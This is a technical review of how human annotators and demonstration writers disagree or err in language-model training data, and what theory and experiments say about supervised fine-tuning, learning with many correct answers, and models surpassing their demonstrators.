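People can give different answers to the same question for at least five reasons. They may make mistakes, such as overlooking a sentence. The question may be ambiguous, so they interpret it differently. They may have different tastes, for example in how long an answer should be, or different values, for example about what a model should refuse to do. One may also know something the others don't, such as enough chemistry to notice an error. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of this research, groups the sources of variation slightly differently, into the data, the task and the annotators. It also separates systematic variation, which a model could learn to predict, from random variation.

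The most detailed count of reasons for disagreement concerns people who rate models' answers. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual ratings behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets previously published only in aggregated form. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, each compared by four people. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five people scored each answer from 1 to 5. Leaving aside pairs on which everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference, raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39 per cent of MultiPref and 24 per cent of HelpSteer2. In 11 per cent of all MultiPref pairs and 15 per cent of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one rater who significantly preferred it. Agreement measured by kappa, with partial credit for near misses, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

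The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs and assigned causes. A pair could have more than one:

| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref (%) | HelpSteer2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 38 | 44 |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20 | 32 |
| Aesthetic taste | 14 | 22 |
| Level of technical detail | 10 | 10 |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20 | 22 |
| Safety | 16 | 0 |
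| Limits of the model's abilities | 4 | 4 |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5 | 4 |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20 | 0 |
| Errors in an answer | 14 | 24 |

Length was the most common cause in both datasets. For example, two answers to whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift had 356 and 53 words. Another prompt ambiguously asked the model to pretend to be a database server, and one answer described what such a server does while the other began to act as one. For a question about Schrödinger's cat, the better explanation depended on how much quantum mechanics the reader already knew.

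The last row of the table covers errors in the models' answers. Some raters may have missed these errors, and others may have noticed them but thought them unimportant, so even this row is not a count of careless raters. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences and that treating them as noise is a mistake.

Their evidence supports this, but they inferred the causes from the texts afterwards and did not ask the raters. When three of them independently labelled 50 more pairs from each dataset to test the categories, their own kappa was just under 0.6. A rater who clicked the wrong button on a pair with one long and one short answer would look the same as a rater who prefers short answers. The share of mistakes may therefore be higher than the table shows.

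People's tastes in length, format and detail presumably affect what they write as well as what they prefer to read. If so, one contractor will write short, plain demonstrations and another will write long ones full of headings, though neither has made a mistake.

### Soft labels and individual annotators

Collecting many more labels is one way to test whether disagreement is only noise. In natural language inference, a common test case, annotators read a premise and a hypothesis and decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier dataset, ChaosNLI, which has 100 labels for each of about 3,000 such items. ChaosNLI includes only items on which the original annotators had not agreed well, and for most of these the disagreement persisted.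 Because of that selection, the result cannot show how common disagreement is, but it does show that more labels will not always resolve it.

Most developers nevertheless reduce several labels to one by majority vote. HelpSteer2's published version also leaves out the samples with the most disagreement. The alternative is a soft label, which gives each option the share of annotators who chose it. For the ten writers, majority vote would give the one-hot target (1, 0, 0), and the soft label would be (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The soft label keeps the three answers of B, which is equally good, but also the one answer of C, which is wrong, because it records how often people gave each answer and not their reasons.

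*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 competition on learning from disagreement. Fifteen teams submitted predictions. In the soft-label track, their systems had to predict the distribution of labels that each text received. In the other track, they had to predict which label a particular annotator chose.

One item from the competition shows why the second track is useful. Four annotators judged whether "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?" ask the same thing, on a scale from −5 to 5. They gave −1, −3, 5 and 4. The average, 1.25, would suggest the questions are weakly related, which none of the annotators thought.

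Results on the individual-annotator track were uneven. The table below shows error rates for irony and inference, and average distances as a share of the scale for the other two tasks. Lower scores are better.

| Task | Annotators | Score when always predicting the commonest label | Score of the best system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irony in online replies, nine languages | 506 | 0.316 | 0.289 |
| Sarcasm in replies | 872 | 0.239 | 0.156 |
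| Whether two questions mean the same | 4 | 0.362 | 0.080 |
| Natural language inference | 4 | 0.345 | 0.124 |

If disagreement were pure noise, no system could beat a good guess at the typical label by predicting individual annotators. The large gains were on the two datasets in which the same four people had labelled every item and explained each choice. On the irony dataset, which had hundreds of annotators, only the winning system was significantly better than the simple baseline. The three best systems overall made their soft labels by predicting each annotator separately and adding up the predictions. However, every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not show that a system can predict new annotators.

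*Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (Sorensen and Choi, 2025) describes the overall winner, a language model with 12 billion parameters. Its prompt contained an average of 16 to 35 earlier labels by the same annotator, depending on the task. Cutting these to a single example worsened the score on the question pairs from 0.119 to 0.216. Leaving out the annotator's age, gender and other personal details changed the score only to 0.122.

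*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar result with much more data. The researchers combined five datasets in which 2,614 people had judged 21,632 texts for qualities such as politeness, offensiveness and safety. They fine-tuned a model to predict each person's rating from the text and either the person's age, gender, race and education or just an identification number. The identification number improved the predictions far more. The personal details helped mainly when a person's combination of them was unique, in which case they worked like an identification number. For people whose ratings were not in the training data, neither was better than using the text alone.

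Annotators therefore have stable habits of their own, which their demographic group hardly predicts. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) compared the four people who labelled the inference dataset from the competition. Each pair had a kappa between 0.31 and 0.41, and one annotator chose "neutral" more often than the others, while another chose "contradiction" most often. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) attributes the disagreement in a case study more to such lasting tendencies, and to certain pairs of annotators who regularly read texts alike, than to the ambiguity of the texts alone. *Who and What?* (2026) adds that much of the variation arises when particular people react differently to particular texts, so neither the person nor the text alone explains it.

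### Telling error from difference

A person can give the same bad answer every time, and an unusual answer may not be a mistake. Two hypothetical populations of writers answering the same prompt help separate these possibilities. In the first, 60 per cent of people always give answer A, 30 per cent always give B and 10 per cent always give the wrong answer C. In the second, each person gives A, B or C with those probabilities each time.

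A researcher who collects one answer from each person will find the same shares in both populations. Two randomly chosen people will also agree equally often in both, with probability

$$0.6^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.46$$

A researcher can tell the two populations apart only by asking the same person twice. In the first population, everyone repeats their earlier answer, so each demonstrator is deterministic even though the group is not. In the second, people agree with themselves 46 per cent of the time, the same rate at which they agree with others.

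*Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) comes close to asking the same person the same question twice. In the study, 33 graduate students judged model-written answers to 720 conversations, with two students for each conversation. At one time the students rated each answer from 1 to 5, and at another they chose the better of two answers or said that neither was better. The researchers could then compare the preference implied by a student's ratings with that student's choice.

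| Who is compared | Same preference (%) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Two students, both rating answers | 54 | 0.38 |
| Two students, both choosing between answers | 59 | 0.40 |
| One student, rating against choosing | 60 | 0.50 |

Students agreed with themselves only slightly more often than with each other. Most of the mismatches were mild, since self-agreement rose to 88 per cent when "neither" counted as compatible with any choice. Most conversations that produced strong disagreement in one format did not do so in the other, so few items were inherently ambiguous.

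Going by these figures, much of the apparent disagreement between people comes from individuals being inconsistent. The experiment probably exaggerates this inconsistency, because the format of the question changed along with the date. Dsouza and Kovatchev suspect that rating and choosing measure slightly different things. They also kept the instructions vague to encourage personal interpretations of quality.

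Weber-Genzel and colleagues asked four annotators to label 500 natural language inference items from ChaosNLI and write a one-sentence explanation for every label. At least a month later, each annotator saw all the labels and explanations without names, including their own, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. The researchers counted a label as an error if the people who gave it no longer accepted any of their own explanations for it.

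| | All labels | Accepted by their own author | Accepted by most of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels with explanations | 1,933 | 1,712 | 1,601 |
| Different labels per item | 1.76 | 1.50 | 1.28 |
| Agreement (1 is perfect) | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

Annotators did not stand by 11 per cent of the labels they had given and explained. If those labels had been the only source of disagreement, removing them would have left about one label per item, but it left an average of 1.50. So both error and legitimate difference were common. Removing labels that other people reject is bound to increase agreement, so the rise in agreement is less impressive than it looks. The researchers had picked items already known to be contentious, and the annotators were master's students in computational linguistics and one of the researchers, so neither number is typical of paid crowd work.

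Two of their items show what such a review can and cannot settle. In one, the premise is that some group made little effort to convert people in Asia, despite the Jesuits' presence there, and the hypothesis is that the Jesuits helped to convert them. One annotator had marked this as both a contradiction and an entailment. The explanation for "entailment" was about a speaker who does not understand, which has nothing to do with Jesuits. All four annotators, including the one who wrote it, rejected that explanation, so it was plainly a slip.

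In the other item, the premise says that a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents for each advertising insert, and the hypothesis says the price can be as high as 5 dollars. One annotator labeled this a contradiction and withdrew the label a month later, but two of the other three annotators found the explanation for it acceptable. The label is therefore an error under the paper's rule, though a majority vote of the other annotators would make it a valid reading. Annotators who change their minds after seeing other people's reasons may be correcting a mistake or just deferring.

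**Using questions with known answers.** A third method needs no second opinion, but it works only if someone knows the answer. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, explain why differences in taste make careless work hard to detect. Suppose an annotator compares two answers attentively a fraction $e$ of the time and tosses a coin otherwise. If an attentive person would choose the first answer with probability $p$, the annotator chooses it with probability

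$$e\,p + \frac{1-e}{2}$$

An annotator who always pays attention ($e = 1$) chooses the first answer 70 per cent of the time on a question that divides people 70 to 30. So does an annotator who pays attention only half the time ($e = 0.5$), and otherwise guesses at random, on a question that divides people 90 to 10. We cannot tell from their choices alone which of them is careless.

When every attentive person would give the same answer to a question, $p$ is 1, and the two annotators would be right 100 and 75 per cent of the time. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend mixing in "golden questions" whose answers are nearly certain. These should look like the ordinary questions, because otherwise annotators could recognise them and make an effort only on those. In experiments with paid participants, golden questions revealed annotators' behaviour better than the usual survey check of telling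 people which option to select.

Repeating a task shows whether a person's answer is stable, reviewing the answer shows whether people will defend it, and comparing it with a known answer shows whether it is right. For example, an annotator who swaps two labels throughout will give consistent answers that don't match the known ones.

An SFT dataset with one answer per prompt usually permits none of these comparisons. If the only recorded answer is B, the data doesn't show whether the writer would give B again or whether other writers would have given A. Majority vote is also impossible, as Ghiasvand and colleagues point out. If a program can check the answers, it can still find wrong demonstrations, but a correct demonstration doesn't show how many other answers would also have been correct. If the dataset records who wrote each answer, a developer can estimate each writer's reliability across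 many prompts, but standard SFT ignores that information.

### Evidence about written demonstrations

Evidence about people who write whole answers is thinner, and much of it is developers' impressions. Meta's team collected 27,540 demonstrations for Llama 2 and set aside millions of examples from other sources, many of which they thought lacked quality and diversity. The smaller set gave notably better results. The team also found that models trained on data from different annotation companies performed markedly differently.

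The team then compared 180 human-written answers with answers from the model they had fine-tuned on such data. To their surprise, the model's answers were often as good. *Llama 2* does not report how often, and the judges were the developers, who were deciding how to divide their budget and went on to spend more of it on comparisons between answers and less on demonstrations.

Looking back, the team described both problems. Even proficient annotators varied a great deal in how they wrote, and the fine-tuned model learned this variety, including the worst-written answers. The team thought that people were more consistent when comparing two answers than when writing one. That is plausible, but the agreement rates for comparisons are not high, and without a similar measure for writing, we can't tell how large the difference is.

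*Llama 2* is now dated, but more recent comparisons have also favored models. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (2025), language researchers judged questions and edited passages for two reading-comprehension tests, CondaQA and DROP. People had written some of them, and a language model had written the rest from the same guidelines. The judges often preferred the model's versions, and in both tests they rated the human-written questions as less valid than the generated ones.

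This is partly because the model followed the guidelines more strictly, which exposed small flaws in the human work that a reader might otherwise have missed. But following guidelines is only one part of quality. The judges were also harsher than one of the study's authors, who repeated the exercise and accepted 94 per cent of one type of generated text as valid, compared with the judges' 84 per cent. The number of errors counted in written work therefore depends on the people assessing it, who also disagree with each other.

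In mathematics and programming, the best models now solve problems that most hired writers could not, so a human demonstrator may well be weaker than the model being trained. But demonstrators' errors are easier to find in these fields, because programs can check many of the results.

Measuring error and variation properly in open-ended writing would require several writers for each prompt, the same writers again some weeks later, and judges to say which answers are acceptable. *DRInQ* (2026), a study of implied meaning in conversation, had several writers for each prompt. Its researchers gave 64 question-intention pairs to a pool of 16 writers who had passed a qualification task. Three people wrote a situation and a suggestive comment for each pair, taking about two minutes each time. The researchers intended the resulting 192 texts as a standard for judging a model's writing. The same design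 could also show how much three competent people differ on one prompt, and how many of their answers a developer would want a model to copy.

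## Is copying enough when a question has many correct answers?

Even when every answer in a dataset is correct, most prompts have other correct answers that the dataset leaves out. Theorists have shown that minimising the log loss on such data works well if the demonstrator's policy is simple enough for the learner to copy, but can fail completely if only the definition of a correct answer is simple.

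### Errors in long answers

An old worry about behaviour cloning is that small errors build up. Once a model produces an odd token, it is in a situation that the demonstrations didn't cover, and it may do worse from there. Earlier analyses therefore multiplied the error per step by the length of the task.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that the log loss avoids this under certain conditions. Let $\Pi$ be the policy class, which is the set of policies that training can choose from. (For a language model, it contains one policy for each setting of the parameters.) Suppose that the demonstrator is deterministic, that its policy $\pi^*$ belongs to $\Pi$, and that the total reward of an answer lies between 0 and 1. Let $n$ now be the number of demonstrations, not tokens, and let $\hat\pi$ be the policy in $\Pi$ with the lowest log loss on them. Then,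 with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected rewards satisfy

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{8\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

With a million policies and $\delta = 0.05$, the logarithm is 17.5, so 10,000 demonstrations bring the learner within 0.014 of the demonstrator. The formula does not include the length of the answer, so the guarantee is the same for a 10-token answer as for a 10,000-token one.

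This works because the log loss of an answer depends only on the probability of the answer as a whole. A standard result, which Foster and colleagues build on, is that minimising the log loss makes the following squared distance between the demonstrator's answers and the learner's shrink in proportion to $1/n$:

$$D^2(p,q) = \sum_y \left(\sqrt{p(y)} - \sqrt{q(y)}\right)^2$$

If the demonstrator always gives one answer and the learner gives it with probability $1-\varepsilon$, this squared distance is between $\varepsilon$ and $2\varepsilon$. The learner departs from the demonstrator somewhere in the answer with probability $\varepsilon$, so it loses at most $\varepsilon$ in reward. The argument does not multiply any error by the number of tokens.

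Length can still matter indirectly, because a longer task may need a more complex policy and so a larger $\Pi$. In experiments with a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, the imitators did about equally well at every length. When the task was to close brackets in the right order, they did worse on longer sequences. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the demonstrator's policy, which had to become more complex as the sequences grew.

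For a large language model, the formula is useful only as a guide to how errors scale. With a billion 32-bit parameters, $\log|\Pi|$ is about 22 billion, so the bound gives no guarantee until there are nearly 180 billion demonstrations. Real models learn from far fewer, for reasons that the number of possible policies does not explain.

The condition that $\pi^*$ belongs to $\Pi$ also matters. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, constructed cases in which some policy in the class is close to the demonstrator, but the policy with the lowest log loss is further away by a factor that grows with sequence length. They also proved that, in the worst case, no loss that adds up one term per token avoids this. Such guarantees also assume that training finds the exact minimum of the loss. Zeng and colleagues point out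 that this is impossible for policy classes like neural networks, and they know of no study of how the remaining error affects performance.

### Fast and slow rates

When the demonstrator is stochastic, Foster and colleagues' bound has two terms. Ignoring constants and a factor of $\log n$, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2 \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

If we treat each answer as a single action, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the reward among the demonstrator's answers to the same prompt. The first term shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$. If we ignore the other factors, a learner needs 100 demonstrations to get within 0.01 of the demonstrator at the $1/n$ rate, and 10,000 at the $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate. Foster and colleagues also proved that on some tasks no algorithm can beat the $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate.

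A learner can rule out policies from single demonstrations when the demonstrator is deterministic, but it has to estimate the share of each answer when the demonstrator's answers vary. Suppose a policy disagrees with a deterministic demonstrator on 1 per cent of prompts. A single demonstration on one of those prompts rules it out, so the chance that it remains after 500 demonstrations is $0.99^{500}$, or less than 1 per cent.

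Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, give an example of the slow case. A prompt has two possible answers, only one of which is right, and the demonstrator gives the right one slightly more than half the time, say 52 per cent. No single demonstration settles which answer is right. After 100 demonstrations the observed share is typically off by 5 percentage points, which hides the difference between 52 and 48. After 10,000 it is typically off by half a point. (The problem disappears if the learner may return two answers and receives credit for the better one, since it can simply return both.)

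It would be easy to conclude that variety among demonstrators makes learning slow, but $\sigma^2$ measures differences in reward, not differences in wording. For the ten writers, the average reward is 0.9 and the variance is

$$0.9 \times (1-0.9)^2 + 0.1 \times (0-0.9)^2 = 0.09$$

If the writer who gave the wrong answer C had given A or B instead, every answer would have earned 1 and the variance would be zero, even though the writers would still disagree. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) states that when all the demonstrator's answers are optimal, as they would be here, and its policy belongs to $\Pi$, the log loss achieves the $1/n$ rate even if the demonstrator is stochastic, so having several correct answers does not worsen the rate.

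### A simple demonstrator or a simple rule

Joshi and colleagues object to the assumption that the demonstrator belongs to a small policy class. To make it, a researcher has to know a good deal about how that person writes, including which of many correct solutions they prefer and how they phrase it. Joshi and colleagues propose an assumption about correctness instead. In the simplest version, the true rule for which answers are correct belongs to a known, finite set $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate rules, each of which specifies the correct answers to every prompt. The demonstrator may choose among the correct answers in any way, however complicated.

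When demonstrations are always correct, assuming that the rule for correct answers comes from a small class is weaker than assuming that the demonstrator's policy does. Any class of policies can be turned into a class of rules that is no larger, by counting an answer as correct if the policy could ever give it. A learner that does well by the demonstrator's rule also does well by the true one. Converting rules into policies can produce a far larger class. If a rule allows two correct answers to each of 100 prompts, a demonstrator could, for each prompt, always give the first answer, always give the second, or toss a coin between them. Those three options alone allow $3^{100}$ policies, or about $5 \times 10^{47}$, for a single rule.

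Copying a demonstrator can be much harder than answering correctly. Suppose every answer to every prompt is correct. A learner then needs no data to get full reward, but Joshi and colleagues prove that no fixed number of demonstrations is always enough to match a particular demonstrator's choices. For any sample size, there can be twice as many equally likely prompts, so at least half never appear in the data. If the demonstrator's choice for each prompt is fixed but arbitrary, the learner can only guess the choices it has not seen.

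Joshi and colleagues think the right goal in answering questions is reward rather than matching the distribution of answers. A mathematics contestant, for example, needs one complete proof and gains nothing from reproducing the mix of proofs that mathematicians write. When there is no clear consensus, they suggest that the model should describe the uncertainty in its answer rather than give each answer as often as some population does.

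The argument that one correct answer is enough is more convincing for a proof than for a request for names or story ideas. A user who asks ten times may want ten different answers, and a reward that scores each answer separately can't measure whether they are all the same. The distribution of answers also matters if developers want to simulate what a population would write. But even when the distribution matters, developers may want variety among good answers rather than an exact copy of the demonstrators' habits and mistakes.

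### Two ways for likelihood to fail

Minimising the log loss is the same as maximising likelihood, the probability the model gives to all the recorded answers together. Joshi and colleagues show how this can fail with only two candidate answers, 0 and 1, and two candidate rules. Under the first rule, 0 is the only correct answer to every prompt, while under the second, both answers are always correct. Suppose the first rule is true, so every demonstration is 0.

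Suppose only 0 is correct, and every demonstration gives 0. The data also fit a rule under which both 0 and 1 are correct, because a demonstrator might still happen to give 0 every time. If the learner can choose any policy that is always correct under at least one of these rules, it can choose one that gives 0 on every prompt in the training data and 1 on all others. This policy has the highest possible likelihood because it gives every recorded answer a probability of 1, but it is wrong on every new prompt. With 100 demonstrations and 10,000 equally likely prompts, it would be right at most 1 per cent of the time.

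The paper's first failure theorem gives the general result for two rules, two answers and infinitely many possible prompts. For every number of demonstrations and every $\epsilon > 0$, there is a distribution of prompts for which some likelihood-maximising policy has an accuracy of at most $\epsilon$, even though the demonstrator is always correct.

The policy that always answers 0 is perfect, yet it has the same likelihood as the one that fails. Log loss fails here because it does not distinguish between the two, and the class is so flexible that a policy's behavior on one prompt does not constrain its behavior on another. A learner could have avoided the problem by noticing that 0 is correct under both rules.

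A natural remedy is to use a much smaller class, with one policy per rule that picks uniformly among the answers that are correct under it. The second failure theorem concerns this class. In one instance of it, there is a single prompt and two rules:

| | Correct answers | Probability that the uniform policy gives $y^*$ |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | $y^*$ and 99 others | 1/100 |
| Rule 2 (true) | $y^*$ and 100 different others | 1/101 |

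The demonstrator always gives $y^*$, which is correct under both rules. The policy for rule 1 gives $y^*$ a slightly higher probability than the policy for rule 2 does, so it has the higher likelihood after one demonstration, and the gap grows with each further one. But its other 99 answers are wrong under the true rule, so it is right only 1 per cent of the time. In general, for every $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, there is an example with one prompt, two rules and $2\lceil 1/\epsilon\rceil$ possible answers in which the unique likelihood-maximising policy has an accuracy of at most $\epsilon$, however many demonstrations there are.

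Here the failure occurs because the class is too small to contain the demonstrator's policy of always giving $y^*$, not because of a tie. The first class, by contrast, is too large to determine what happens on new prompts.

### Learning by weighting the rules

Joshi and colleagues' alternative keeps a weight for each candidate rule. It processes the prompts one at a time, and it never finds out whether its own answers were correct. It starts by giving each rule a weight of 1 and then repeats the following steps:

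1. For the new prompt, add up the weights of the rules under which each possible answer is correct, and give the answer with the highest total.
2. Look at the demonstrated answer. Set the weight of a rule to zero if the demonstrated answer is wrong under it.
3. Double the weight of a rule if the demonstrated answer is correct under it but the learner's own answer is wrong. Leave the other weights unchanged.

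The doubling in step 3 does not require knowing whether the learner made a mistake. If one of the doubled rules is the true one, the learner did make a mistake, and that rule should count for more next time.

This learner makes at most $\log_2|\mathcal{R}|$ mistakes, and the proof is short. In a given round, let $u$ be the total weight of the rules under which the learner's answer is correct and the demonstrated answer is wrong. Let $v$ be the total weight of the rules under which the reverse holds. The learner chose the answer with the most weight behind it, so $u \ge v$. The update removes at least $u$ and adds $v$, so the total weight never rises above its starting value, $|\mathcal{R}|$. The true rule never drops to zero, because the demonstrations are correct, and its weight doubles with every mistake. After $M$ mistakes, its weight is $2^M$, which cannot exceed the total:

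$$2^M \le |\mathcal{R}| \quad\Rightarrow\quad M \le \log_2|\mathcal{R}|$$

For a million rules, that is at most 19 mistakes, however many prompts there are.

Deleting the rules that conflict with the data and taking a majority vote among the rest is not enough. Suppose there are 100 rules, and each new prompt has two candidate answers. Answer P is correct under every remaining rule except the true one, and answer Q is correct under the true rule and all but two of the others. The demonstrator gives Q every time. A majority vote starts with 99 votes for P and 98 for Q, so it chooses P and is wrong. The demonstration eliminates only two rules, and the same thing happens again, for 49 mistakes in all. With doubling, the true rule soon decides the vote:

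| Round | Weight of the true rule | Other rules left | Weight behind P | Weight behind Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 99 | 99 | 98 |
| 2 | 2 | 97 | 97 | 97 |
| 3 | 4 | 95 | 95 | 97 |

Even if the tie in the second round goes the wrong way, the learner makes two mistakes and then answers Q every time.

A developer could turn this procedure into an ordinary trained policy by running it once through the dataset, keeping the policy from every step, and picking one at random for each new prompt. If the demonstrations are correct, the resulting policy's expected error shrinks as $\log|\mathcal{R}|/n$. A version with gentler updates tolerates demonstrators who make errors, but its rate is slower, at $1/\sqrt{n}$.

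The learner does not need to find the true rule. In the example with answers 0 and 1, it answers 0 from the start because answer 0 has a weight of 2 and answer 1 has a weight of 1. It never learns whether 1 would also have been correct.

### From rules to language models

The number of mistakes is logarithmic in the number of rules, but the computation grows much faster because a direct implementation stores and updates one weight per rule. If the rules are the possible settings of a neural network that scores answers, their number is exponential in the number of parameters. Step 1 also requires finding the best answer among all possible texts. Joshi and colleagues hope for a workable approximation but do not offer one.

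It is also unclear which rules, or candidate definitions of a correct answer, a developer should start from. The guarantee for correct demonstrations requires a set of rules that includes the true one, but pretraining produces a policy rather than such a set. *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David, 2026) shows that even with only three rules, if none fits the data exactly and the learner sees only one correct answer per prompt, its excess mistakes over the best rule can keep growing in proportion to the number of prompts.

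Infinite sets of rules are another difficulty. *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold, 2026) adapts the weighting method to an infinite list of candidate rules by giving later ones smaller starting weights and adding them gradually. The number of mistakes then grows with the logarithm of the true rule's position in the list. This works if the list can be ordered sensibly, but it does not make every infinite class learnable in the usual sense, where one sample size must be enough for every rule in the class.

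*PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three possible answers and a set of possible rules for which answers are correct. Under every rule but one, answer 1 is correct for all prompts, and either 2 or 3 is also correct, depending on the prompt. Under the remaining rule, 2 and 3 are always correct and 1 never is. If the demonstrator never gives 1, no number of demonstrations can guarantee that the learner will do well. Checking once whether 1 is correct would be enough, because the learner could then always answer 1 if it is and always answer 2 if it isn't.

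This example shows a limit of demonstrations that applies whatever loss is used. A correct answer doesn't show whether a different answer is wrong. When a program can check answers, even a little of this feedback may be more useful than many more demonstrations. Hanneke and colleagues also prove that, for some infinite classes, reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ can take on the order of $1/\varepsilon^{\ell}$ demonstrations when each prompt has up to $\ell$ correct answers. If the learner saw all the correct answers to each training prompt, about $1/\varepsilon$ prompts would be enough.

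The two failure theorems are weaker evidence against SFT than they may seem, because both depend on a particular policy class. Pretraining and shared parameters influence which of the policies that fit the data a real language model learns, so a model trained only on the answer 0 will very probably answer 0 to similar new prompts. It can also learn to give $y^*$ every time, which the uniform policies in the second theorem cannot. The theorems prove that likelihood maximisation can fail even when the rule for correctness is simple, but not that fine-tuning a pretrained model must fail.

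In *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) report experiments that support this reading. They trained small language models by reinforcement learning on arithmetic puzzles and mathematics problems, then used these models as demonstrators for students that were fresh copies of the same starting models. Each student was able to represent its demonstrator because the two had the same architecture, and students trained by SFT matched their demonstrators' performance on all the tasks. When the demonstrations for school mathematics problems came instead from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a much larger model that solves over 95 per cent of those problems, the student performed well below the demonstrator.

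The researchers attribute the gap to what the smaller model can represent. That is plausible, but a larger model's solutions also differ more from what the student would have written at the start, so the student may have had more to learn from the same kind of training. Either way, SFT worked when the student could learn to imitate the demonstrator, even though many answers were correct.

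## Can a model do better than the people it copies?

In the experiments just described, the students trained by SFT at best matched their demonstrators. People's demonstrations contain mistakes, so a developer would prefer a model that learns the skill without the errors. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) say a model transcends the experts who produced its data when it earns a higher average reward than the best of them. They prove that a model that copies the experts exactly can't do this, but that decoding at a low temperature sometimes makes it possible.

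### An exact copy is only average

Suppose $k$ experts have policies $f_1, \dots, f_k$, and each prompt in the dataset goes to one of them at random. With unlimited data and a model that can fit anything, minimising the log loss gives the average of their policies:

$$\bar f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x)$$

Expected reward is linear in these probabilities, because it multiplies each answer's reward by the answer's probability and adds up the results. The reward of the average policy is therefore the average of the experts' rewards:

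$$R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

If three experts are right 95, 85 and 60 per cent of the time, a perfect copy of the group is right 80 per cent of the time. Adding more experts doesn't help, and it doesn't matter whether they make the same mistakes or different ones. The copy is as accurate as the best expert only if all the experts are equally good.

### Low temperature as a majority vote

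The proof assumes sampling at temperature 1. Greedy decoding instead amounts to a vote among the experts, because it always picks the answer to which they assign the highest average probability.

A model trained on the ten writers answers correctly 90 per cent of the time with sampling and 100 per cent of the time with greedy decoding. On a single prompt, greedy decoding only matches the best writers, since nine of the ten were already right. But suppose the ten writers answer ten prompts, and each makes one mistake, on a different prompt from everyone else's. Each writer then scores 90 per cent, while the greedy model scores 100 per cent because the most common answer to every prompt is correct. If one writer had made all ten mistakes, the other nine would have perfect scores and the greedy model could only equal them. In both cases the greedy model never gives answer B, which was as good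 as A.

Greedy decoding isn't strictly necessary. Zhang and colleagues proved that the greedy model beats the best expert if and only if the model also does so at every temperature below some positive threshold.

How much a vote helps depends on how the errors are distributed. When voters err independently on questions with two possible answers, and each is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority vote among 11 is right 75 per cent of the time and one among 101 about 98 per cent. If each voter is right only 40 per cent of the time, voting makes things worse, and the majority of 11 is right 25 per cent of the time. Errors that many people share have the same effect, because the majority then chooses the wrong answer.

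With more possible answers, the right one can win with far less than half the vote. Zhang and colleagues show this for a single expert who picks at random from all possible answers a fraction $\eta$ of the time and otherwise gives the best answer. With 100 possible answers, one of them correct, and $\eta = 0.9$, this expert gives the right answer 10.9 per cent of the time and each wrong answer 0.9 per cent. The greedy model is always right. So the data need not come from many people, as long as the errors are scattered. A second proof covers a group in which each expert is perfect in one field and guesses at random in the others. Random guesses favour no particular answer, so the greedy model is perfect in every field.

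### The chess experiment

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained language models with 50 million parameters to predict the next character in records of human chess games. The records covered about a billion games from lichess.org, a free chess site. The models were given no board and no rules. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, a second up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. Each then played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess engine, at three of its weaker settings. A model lost any game in which it failed five times in a row to produce a legal move.

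At a temperature of 0.001, which is nearly greedy, the first two models reached a rating of about 1500. (Elsewhere the paper gives the first model's rating as about 1450.) Both therefore surpassed every player in their training data, the first by more than 400 points. The third model did not surpass the players in its training data.

The researchers then analysed 100 games played by the first model to see where the improvement came from. For each position, they compared the move it chose at a temperature of 0.001 with moves it might have made at temperature 1, and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each. The lower temperature raised this chance from 37.8 to 40.0 per cent on average, and by more than 5 points in some positions. The model picked the move Stockfish rated best 29.6 per cent of the time, up from 22.6 per cent at temperature 1. In most positions the chance of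 winning hardly changed, which fits the idea that weak players choose reasonable moves until they blunder, and blunder in different ways.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because its data was less diverse. A player rated 1000 may play like a player rated 1500 who makes random errors, but the same may not be true of players rated 1500 and 2000. The stronger players' moves did vary less in common positions, but the researchers could measure this only in positions with more than 100 recorded moves, which excludes most of the middle of the game. The two successful models also reached nearly the same level, so there might simply be a limit to how well a small network can play from text alone.

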